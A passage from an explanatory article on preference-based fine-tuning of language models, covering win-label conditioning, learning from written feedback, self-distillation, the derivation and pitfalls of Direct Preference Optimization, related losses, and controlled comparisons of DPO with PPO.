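| After a third round | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 63% |
| Exact RLHF solution at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 62% |

Three rounds of conditioning on a win move the policy about as far as the exact RLHF solution does in one step. A developer using RLHF can go further by lowering $\beta$, but conditioning on a win has no such setting.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that the win rate after one round, averaged over prompts, is

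$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}[w(y)]$$

where the variance is over the original policy's answers to a prompt. If its answers are all equally good, the variance is zero and one round achieves nothing. The best case is a policy with a great many answers in a strict order of quality. The better of two samples then beats a third two times in three, so the win rate cannot exceed 67%. This is a practical reason to collect varied answers for comparison.

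Labels for first place in a larger group go further. Among $K$ independent samples each has a chance of $1/K$ of coming first, so the factor is at most $K$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the matching limit on the distance from the original policy:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

The limit is 0.19 nats for $K = 2$, 0.64 for $K = 4$ and 1.84 for $K = 16$. Moving 10 nats would require the top-ranked answer out of about 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true distance can be well below this formula and proposes a closer estimate.

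Quark's experiments show the benefit of repeated rounds. When Lu and colleagues took every sample from the original GPT-2 instead of the current policy, 18.3% of prompts had a toxic continuation, compared with 3.5% in the full method. With the amount of training held constant, sampling more often also reduced toxicity. Dividing the pool into more groups reduced it too, as the formula predicts, because each label becomes rarer. Using more groups also moved the policy further from the original and made the text slightly less fluent.

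The limit is what perfect training would achieve, and real training can fall short of it. In experiments with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, Zhang and Ranganath found that fine-tuning on winners gave roughly the win rate their theory predicted, while RLHF trained with PPO did much worse than the exact solution to its objective. A method with a lower limit can therefore perform better in practice if it is easier to optimise.

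### Asking for more than the data contains

Developers could in principle get past the limit by training on scores from 1 to 7 and prompting for a 10, if the policy generalised to the new label. But Bayes' rule then divides by $P(c) = 0$, and the training loss doesn't constrain what the policy writes after a label absent from the training data. The policy might extend the trend from 5 to 6 to 7, ignore the unfamiliar number, or produce nonsense.

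Even familiar labels don't guarantee the requested quality. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM doesn't check whether the policy's answers have the attributes in the prompt. SteerLM 2.0 draws several answers for each prompt and set of attributes, then uses a reward model to calculate how probable each answer ought to be. A KL loss moves the policy towards those probabilities. This brings the judge back into policy training, which the first version had avoided. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that a policy trained with the original method drifted far from its starting model and had a very high perplexity, though this was a reimplementation.

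Training on quality labels can also teach a policy to favour answers that got high ratings by luck. Suppose a prompt has two equally common answers, a careful one that annotators always rate 6 out of 10, and a confident guess. Two in five annotators don't check the guess and rate it 9, while the rest find the mistake and rate it 1, so it averages 4.2. But a policy prompted with "9" will always guess, because no careful answer received a 9. The policy learns that guesses can get a 9 without learning how often they fail. Decision Transformer fails for the same reason in tasks where chance strongly affects the reward.

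A reward model that predicts the average rating would correctly favour the careful answer. A label for winning a comparison would too, since the careful answer beats the guess 60% of the time, but one round of training would only raise the careful answer's probability from 50% to 55%. High numerical targets are the riskiest. Developers can avoid most of the problem by labelling each answer with an average or predicted score instead of a single person's rating, which is another reason to let a network write the labels. Luck has little effect on Quark because its classifiers always give the same text the same score, but their systematic errors remain.

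### Written feedback as the label

A number or a single word leaves out most of what a judge noticed. "Correct but repetitive" and "concise but full of typos" might both be scored 0.8. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the judge's written comment as the label. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano wrote comments on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The policy was trained with the ordinary next-token loss to predict each answer from the question and the comment.

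To use the policy, the user puts a favourable comment before the question. Learning to write bad answers on request did not stop the policy from writing good ones. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the original model scored 63.8%. The trained policy scored 68.5% when the comment called for an accurate and clear answer, and 17.1% when it called for an incoherent one.

Luo and colleagues hoped that comments would also help with unseen labels. Image generators can draw a banana surfing on the ocean by combining familiar words, even if no training image showed one. A policy trained on answers with the comments "correct but long" and "short but wrong" might likewise learn to write one that is both correct and short. However, their proof guarantees the right behaviour only for comments that occur in the training data.

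In a second stage, the policy answered new questions after favourable comments, GPT-5-nano commented on the new answers, and the policy trained on the results. The main comparison was with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a successor to PPO that needs no value network. GRPO draws several answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage as its score minus the group's average.

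| Training | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Fixed dataset, correct answers only | 30.4% |
| Fixed dataset, all answers with comments | 28.8% |
| Comments, then rounds of fresh answers | 38.7% |
| GRPO with GPT-5-nano's scores | 38.4% |

The comments added less than two points on a fixed dataset, where filtering worked better. They added about ten more once the policy could learn from its own new answers, as would be expected from the limit on conditioning. This also suggests that most of GRPO's gain came from fresh samples rather than numerical rewards.

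The method uses more of the usual components than its title implies. A separate judge, GPT-5-nano, gave the numerical scores that determined which comments counted as favourable. For the fixed dataset, Luo and colleagues picked one correct and one incorrect answer per problem, which requires knowing the solutions. They also had to remove comments about length, because a policy prompted for concise answers wrote short ones, received approving comments, trained on them and wrote still shorter ones. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, adds that a policy trained in this way may learn to follow criticism even when the criticism is wrong.

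### Learning from a copy that has the feedback

Label methods need the user to supply the right label. Self-distillation removes this need by training the policy to write, without feedback, what it would have written with it. "Distillation" means training one model to match another's token probabilities. Here both are versions of the same model. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, proposed a method called SDPO, which works as follows:

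1. The policy writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$.
2. A program runs or checks the answer and returns feedback $f$, such as an error message.
3. A copy of the policy, called the self-teacher, has $f$ in its prompt and computes the probability of every token in the original answer. It doesn't write a new one.
4. Training moves the policy's token probabilities towards those of the self-teacher.

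For a possible token $v$ at position $t$, the update is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the advantage

$$\hat A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. The policy writes a correct function, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The self-teacher lowers the probability of the few tokens that extend the range to $n$ and barely changes the rest. If the probability of one such token drops from 0.9 to 0.1, its advantage is −2.2. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage. nostalgebraist had wanted people to mark the bad tokens in an answer, and here the policy marks them itself, using a comment on the whole answer.

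Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 recent programming problems, using a random half of each problem's tests for feedback and the full set for evaluation. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers written by the self-teacher gave only 42.7%, even though it used twice as much generated text. SDPO still beat GRPO when they averaged the token advantages into one number per answer, so part of the gain comes from the richer feedback and part from applying it token by token.

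The quality of the self-teacher is limited by how well the model can interpret feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. SDPO also needs a self-teacher that changes slowly. When the self-teacher always used the latest parameters, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Keeping the self-teacher close to the starting model raised the peak to 50.6%.

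SDPO can also learn from pass-or-fail results alone. It gives the self-teacher a successful answer from the same batch as feedback on a failed one. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% with this method, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. A preferred answer could likewise serve as feedback on a rejected one, but these experiments used tasks with checkable solutions rather than human preferences.

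A related method trains on the improved answer instead. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the policy attempts a question, receives feedback and tries again. Training then makes good second attempts more likely as responses to the original question, with no feedback in the prompt.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied written feedback to open-ended chat, where no program can check the answers. Its method, GOLF, puts a group's failed answers and the criticisms of each into one prompt, from which the policy writes improved versions. If every answer in the group has failed, GOLF replaces one with a successful improved version before the GRPO update, because equal failures would all have an advantage of zero and the policy would learn nothing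 from them. GOLF also trains the policy on the task of improving answers.

GOLF used 7,500 prompts from real conversations to raise the average score of Qwen3-8B on chat and writing benchmarks from 54.0 to 69.3, while the best alternative reached 67.1. Huang and colleagues reported that GOLF needed about 2.2 times fewer training steps than GRPO with numerical rewards alone. On Llama 3.1 8B its lead was much larger, at 50.2 to 40.9, but nearly half of it comes from one of the six scores. GOLF keeps the numerical reward, and a judge with 235 billion parameters supplies both the scores and the criticisms.

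## Direct Preference Optimization drops the separate reward model (2023)

Most of the label methods still used a separate network or program to judge answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on human comparisons without one. They kept the goal of RLHF, a high reward with a KL penalty, but turned it into a loss computed from the policy's own probabilities. They started from the exact solution to that objective, which researchers had known since 2019 but could not use directly because nobody can compute its normalising constant.

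### The derivation

The exact solution gives the best policy for a known reward. DPO comes from solving the same equation for the reward.

1. **Start from the exact solution.** For a reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on any particular answer.

2. **Take logarithms and solve for the reward.** With $h^*(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\big[\pi^*(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$, this gives

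$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

3. **Substitute this into the Bradley–Terry formula.** With $y_w$ for the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser), the chance of the recorded choice is

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,h^*(y_w) + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,h^*(y_l) - \beta \log Z(x)\big)$$

4. **Cancel the constant.** Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is easy to compute.

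5. **Fit the policy to the choices.** Let $h_\theta$ be the same log-ratio for the policy in training. Using it in place of $h^*$ and taking minus the logarithm gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with a different score, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,h_\theta(y)$, known as the implicit reward. In the earlier example, the three answers had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy's implicit rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z = 0.77$, so the differences between the answers' rewards are correct.

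Rafailov and colleagues prove that scoring answers this way loses nothing important. Under mild assumptions, any reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy plus a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The proof concerns the ideal solution, so it doesn't guarantee that DPO and PPO learn the same policy from a limited set of comparisons.

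### One pair, one update

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The chosen answer is now about 7 times as probable as before and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. Their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5, so the policy predicts the annotator's choice with a probability of 62%. The loss is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start, when the policy was identical to the reference model.

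| Log-ratio of chosen answer | Log-ratio of rejected answer | Margin | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| +5 | −25 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |

The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update, is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

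Training moves against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and the second lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, sets the strength of the update. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 for the pair above and 0.05 once the margin reaches 3. The factor is above 0.5 when the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round. The terms in the brackets resemble the loss that nostalgebraist had proposed for good and bad tokens, applied to whole answers. That loss could keep lowering the probability of bad text indefinitely, while DPO's updates shrink as the policy learns the pair. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting factor, the policy could degenerate.

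As in RLHF, a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. To reach a margin of 3, the two log-ratios must differ by 30 at $\beta = 0.1$ but by only 6 at $\beta = 0.5$. In *Lecture 6* of the RLHF course, Lambert points out that DPO differs from PPO, which applies its penalty to each new sample it draws. DPO draws no samples, so the dataset and $\beta$ determine how far the policy should move from the reference model.

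### What DPO removes and what it keeps

Of the four networks in standard RLHF, DPO removes the reward and value networks and keeps the policy and the reference model. It also removes all sampling during training, and Lambert's version of the loss takes four lines of code. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and shares its faults, such as being unable to represent circular preferences. It also still gives every answer a score, but through the policy rather than a separate reward network. Lambert thinks this is widely misunderstood and describes DPO as "learning a reward model at its core".

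Unlike next-token prediction, DPO also makes rejected text less probable. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO update into a positive part, which is fine-tuning on the chosen answer with a varying weight, and a negative part, which has no counterpart in ordinary language-model training.

### The first comparison with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance from the reference model. It beat a version of PPO that used the true reward, so PPO's shortfall here came from poor optimisation rather than a faulty reward model.

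The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The policy was GPT-J, so the summaries in the data came from other models. GPT-4 judged the new summaries against human-written ones. The researchers then tested the same policies on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training.

| Summaries preferred to human-written ones | DPO | PPO |
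|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 61% | 57% |
| News articles | 36% | 26% |

When people compared the two policies' Reddit summaries, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when asked to consider conciseness but only 47% with a simpler prompt, so the result depended partly on the prompt. Fine-tuning on only the chosen summaries barely improved the model. That comparison with DPO bears most directly on the case for next-token training, because both methods used the same data and starting model but different losses.

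The third task, dialogue, had no proper PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or setting with which it beat the untrained base model. For comparison, they instead drew 128 answers from a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this procedure, which requires much more computation.

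The results showed that DPO could work at least as well as the PPO implementations then available to academic researchers. They are weaker evidence about how DPO compares with more carefully tuned PPO, which later experiments tested. Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF at the time, and that finding suitable data and settings for DPO took until about the autumn of 2023. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made DPO popular.

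### How the chosen answer can lose probability

The second and third rows of the worked example have the same loss, but in the third row both answers are less probable than under the reference model. The loss depends only on the margin, so training can lower it while making the preferred answer less probable. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a small GPT-2 trained on the same 100 pairs for 1,000 passes. The average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected answers fell from −259 to −437.

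Some decline is expected even in a perfect policy. *From r to Q* (2024), a follow-up by some of DPO's inventors, points out that the implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's own answers, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average must fall below zero as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. In the example with three answers, it is −0.27 for the exact solution. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO. Those answers are then typical of what the reference model produces, so their average log-probability has to fall during DPO. In the follow-up's experiment on summaries, the implicit rewards of the chosen answers declined when the reference model had been fine-tuned this way, but stayed above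 zero when it had not.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found a less benign cause. DPO's derivation assumes a KL penalty over all possible answers, but they prove that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset gives exactly the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which penalty applies. Under the narrower penalty, the best policy cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset to at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its original value if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This condition usually holds because the dataset has only two answers per prompt.

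The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so the lost probability must move to other answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) measured a shift towards answers outside the training data. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which most of the lost probability goes to whatever the model already gave the highest probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same effect in a 410-million-parameter model and adds that already improbable text is suppressed especially strongly.

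Whether this matters depends on which answers become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, with one prompt and one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt.

| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
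| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The first row is harmless because the model's answer is still yes. In the other rows, training on two answers with similar meanings made an answer with a different or opposite meaning more likely. Razin and colleagues trace this to how a model picks tokens. It compares its internal state, a long list of numbers, with a similar list for every token. Training it to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state along the difference between those two tokens' lists. Subtracting one list from the other cancels much of what the words have in common, and the remaining direction can point towards "Yes".

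For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score computed from the model's internal states. If $H_w$ is the sum of the states over all tokens of the chosen answer and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction. In tests, the pairs with the highest scores lowered the probability of the chosen answers the most, while the pairs with the lowest scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also names similar answers as an important cause and attributes the similarity to the way developers generate modern preference datasets.

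Razin and colleagues showed the practical danger when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They drew two answers per request from each model and marked refusals as better. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, since the models already refused most requests. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

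### Remedies

Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusals by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar after correcting for length. Using a separate, human-labelled set of clearly different answers also worked.

Another remedy brings next-token prediction back into the loss. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

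where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the added term. They had Llama 2 70B write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The table gives the accuracy on new problems after one round of training.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the correct solutions | 65.2% |
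| DPO with the next-token term | 73.1% |

Neither half of the loss did as well alone. Without the added term, the correct solutions lost probability during training. With fine-tuning alone, the incorrect solutions gained almost as much probability as the correct ones, because the two share a lot of text. Repeating the combined method for four rounds, with new solutions each time, raised accuracy to 81.6%. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports better results with this loss than with plain DPO. In the refusal experiment, an added next-token term stopped the decline too, but filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate more.

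Pipano and colleagues instead changed the penalty. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides each answer's $\beta$ by the ratio of its current probability to its original one. If a chosen answer falls to half its original probability, its $\beta$ doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model. They trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's.

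| Passes through the data | Win rate with DPO | Win rate with SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but its policy was barely better than the original model. It used settings common for DPO, so tuning them might improve it. After one pass, when developers might sensibly have stopped, DPO was slightly ahead.

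A policy can improve even as the probability of the chosen answers falls. In *AIPO* (2024), a variant of DPO improved the policy while making both the chosen and rejected answers less probable, though the final method added a next-token term as a precaution. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction-following that the effect is often harmless there. It is still worth monitoring. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for customer-service agents and found that a positive implicit reward for the chosen answers identified good versions of the policy better than a large margin did.

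### Related methods

DPO is one of several methods that train the policy directly on preferences. These methods differ in the data they accept, how they score an answer, and whether they add a next-token term.

SLiC appeared shortly before DPO. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, reported that it was competitive with PPO on Reddit summaries and could learn from comparisons collected for a different model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a loss with two parts:

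$$L_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$$

The first part is zero once the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by at least $\delta$. The second part is supervised fine-tuning on an example answer $y_{\text{target}}$, which keeps the policy from drifting. RRHF, also from 2023, also combines a ranking loss with fine-tuning on the best answer, but it averages log-probabilities over tokens so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.

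Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) learns from whole rankings through the Plackett–Luce model. If $s_1$ is the score of the best of $n$ answers and $s_n$ that of the worst, its ranking loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n}e^{s_j}}$$

PRO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token and adds fine-tuning on the top answer. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version of DPO for rankings, which uses the implicit reward as the score. Both methods learn from the same information as Branwen's numbered list, but they encode the order in the loss instead of the text.

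Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) addresses overfitting. If every annotator chooses the same answer, DPO can always reduce its loss by widening the margin, however large $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty loses its force. IPO sets a fixed target for the gap between the log-ratios:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, equal to the gap in the worked pair, so IPO would not widen the gap further, while DPO would. The chosen answer can still lose probability under IPO, because IPO also depends only on the gap. Razin and colleagues found that this happens with IPO too.

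In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) account for how strongly people prefer one answer over another, which DPO ignores. They subtract an offset from the margin before applying the sigmoid, with larger offsets for stronger preferences. With an offset of 1, the worked pair's loss would be 0.97 instead of 0.47, so training would push harder to widen the margin. On Reddit summaries, with offsets set from human quality scores, the method's summaries beat human-written ones more often on average than DPO's did.

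Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from individual answers marked good or bad, such as by a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it doesn't need pairs. It compares each answer's log-ratio with a baseline, which estimates how far the policy has moved on average, and trains the policy to put good answers above the baseline and bad ones below it. The same data could be used to add a quality label to each training text, but KTO changes the loss instead of the text.

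Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) drops the reference model and combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Its loss is next-token prediction on the chosen answer plus a weighted penalty

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\Big)$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are average probabilities per token (geometric means). If they are 0.8 and 0.5, the odds are 4 and 1, and the penalty is $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22. ORPO comes closer to ordinary language-model training than DPO does, but the penalty still lowers the probability of rejected text.

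| Method | Data | Reference model in the loss? | Next-token term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs or rankings | Yes | No |
| SLiC | Pairs | No | Yes |
| RRHF | Rankings | No | Yes |
| PRO | Rankings | No | Yes |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | No |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Yes | No |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Yes |

### Preferences as a distribution to learn

These losses embody different assumptions about how an annotator chooses. Dumoulin and colleagues make the assumptions explicit by treating preference learning as density estimation, which means working out a probability distribution from data. Comparisons provide indirect evidence about a distribution $p^*$, which represents the annotator's taste. In the simplest case, the annotator chooses A over B with probability

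$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(A)+p^*(B)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with probabilities as the strengths. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that a perfectly fitted reward model then has $e^{r}$ proportional to the distribution $p^*$. A policy fitted with its own log-probability as the score learns $p^*$ itself, so if the annotator prefers A to B 80% of the time, the policy produces A four times as often as B.

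If the annotator follows this rule, DPO's best policy is different:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10. If A and B are equally likely under the reference model, a four-to-one preference for A produces a policy that writes A about a million times as often as B. DPO recovers $p^*$ only if the annotator judges how much an answer improves on what the reference model would write. Whether DPO learns people's preferences or exaggerates them therefore depends on how annotators judge answers, which the comparisons alone may not reveal.

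The simple rule also favors short texts, because longer texts contain more tokens and so have lower probabilities. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on long sentences and used it as a simulated annotator. It preferred short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time, although it almost never generated short ones. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens, as RRHF does, largely corrected this bias.

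Pooling choices from annotators with different preferences causes a more serious failure. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes it hot, then combined their choices without recording who made them. The fitted model produced lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. Similarly, when one simulated annotator liked sentences of up to 20 tokens and another liked sentences of 30 to 50, the trained language model often wrote medium-length ones. When a single annotator liked both lengths, the model learned to write both. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers' tastes without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed with the language model.

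## Experiments comparing direct methods with PPO (from 2024)

The first tests of DPO compared it with PPO policies that academic researchers had struggled to train well, so the tests couldn't show how the two methods compared at their best. In a fair comparison, both methods use the same starting model, preference data and prompts, and researchers tune both with similar effort. A single judge that neither method trained against scores the results. Even then, PPO uses more computation because the model generates new answers throughout training.

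In December 2023, Lambert explained in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* why earlier comparisons had settled little. DPO seemed to need unusual settings, such as a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of about 0.0000005. NVIDIA had found a slight advantage for PPO on its HelpSteer data, but with a learning rate 18 times as high. The makers of Starling, an open chat model, saw no significant gain from DPO in a preliminary test, but their starting model had already had another form of preference training. Lambert attributed the success of Zephyr and Tülu to good data and a search for the right settings, and thought it was partly chance that they had been trained with DPO rather than PPO. He expected clear answers to take at least another six months. The main controlled studies appeared between April and June 2024.

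### Dialogue and code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported the strongest results for PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogue comparisons. They also tested an iterative form of DPO. In each round, the policy generates new answers, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. A different reward model scored the finished policies, and GPT-4 compared their answers with the chosen answers in the dataset.

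| Method | Reward score | GPT-4 preferred the policy | GPT-4 preferred the dataset's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | – | – |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 28% | 39% |
| PRO | 0.529 | 37% | 37% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55% | 24% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55% | 27% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57% | 22% |

Iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap in reward score between DPO and PPO. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO's answers won 42% to 30% against DPO's and 36% to 28% against iterative DPO's.

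A second dataset, SafeRLHF, has separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The starting model was trained on different data, so the answers in the comparisons were unlike its own. The table shows helpfulness relative to a model released by the dataset's makers.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
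| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO's results depended heavily on which preference pairs it was trained on. When trained on fresh samples, it was as safe as PPO but much less helpful. Xu and colleagues also compared the two methods on a small artificial problem with eight possible answers per prompt. DPO raised the probability of one answer that did not appear in the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers improbable.

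The code experiments didn't use a reward model, so they provide less evidence about reward models. Automatic tests determined the reward for PPO, which was 10 if a program passed them all and 0 otherwise. The same tests labelled programs as correct or incorrect for iterative DPO. The table shows the results for a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama.

| Problems solved | Starting model | Iterative DPO | PPO |
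|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory level, five attempts | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition level, five attempts | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContest, ten submissions chosen from 1,000 programs | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Ordinary DPO solved no CodeContest problems and produced many meaningless fragments of code. PPO's advantage depended on model size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly worse than the starting model at every difficulty level of APPS.

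PPO needed careful tuning to beat iterative DPO at coding. The first version, with batches of 64, solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, fewer than iterative DPO and less than half as many as the starting model. Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised this to 38.1%, using larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same three changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even the first version beat iterative DPO.

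Xu and colleagues mainly varied the data when testing DPO, so it is unclear whether they tuned DPO and PPO equally. Pang and colleagues had greatly improved DPO on mathematics by adding a next-token term to its loss, and the same change might have prevented DPO's collapse on code.

### The effects of data, algorithm, judge and prompts

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller advantage for PPO in a broader study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, which averaged 56.8 on 11 benchmarks, and changed one part of the training at a time.

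| Change | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Data: worst to best of 14 datasets, all with DPO | 51.5 → 61.0 |
| Algorithm: DPO to PPO, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
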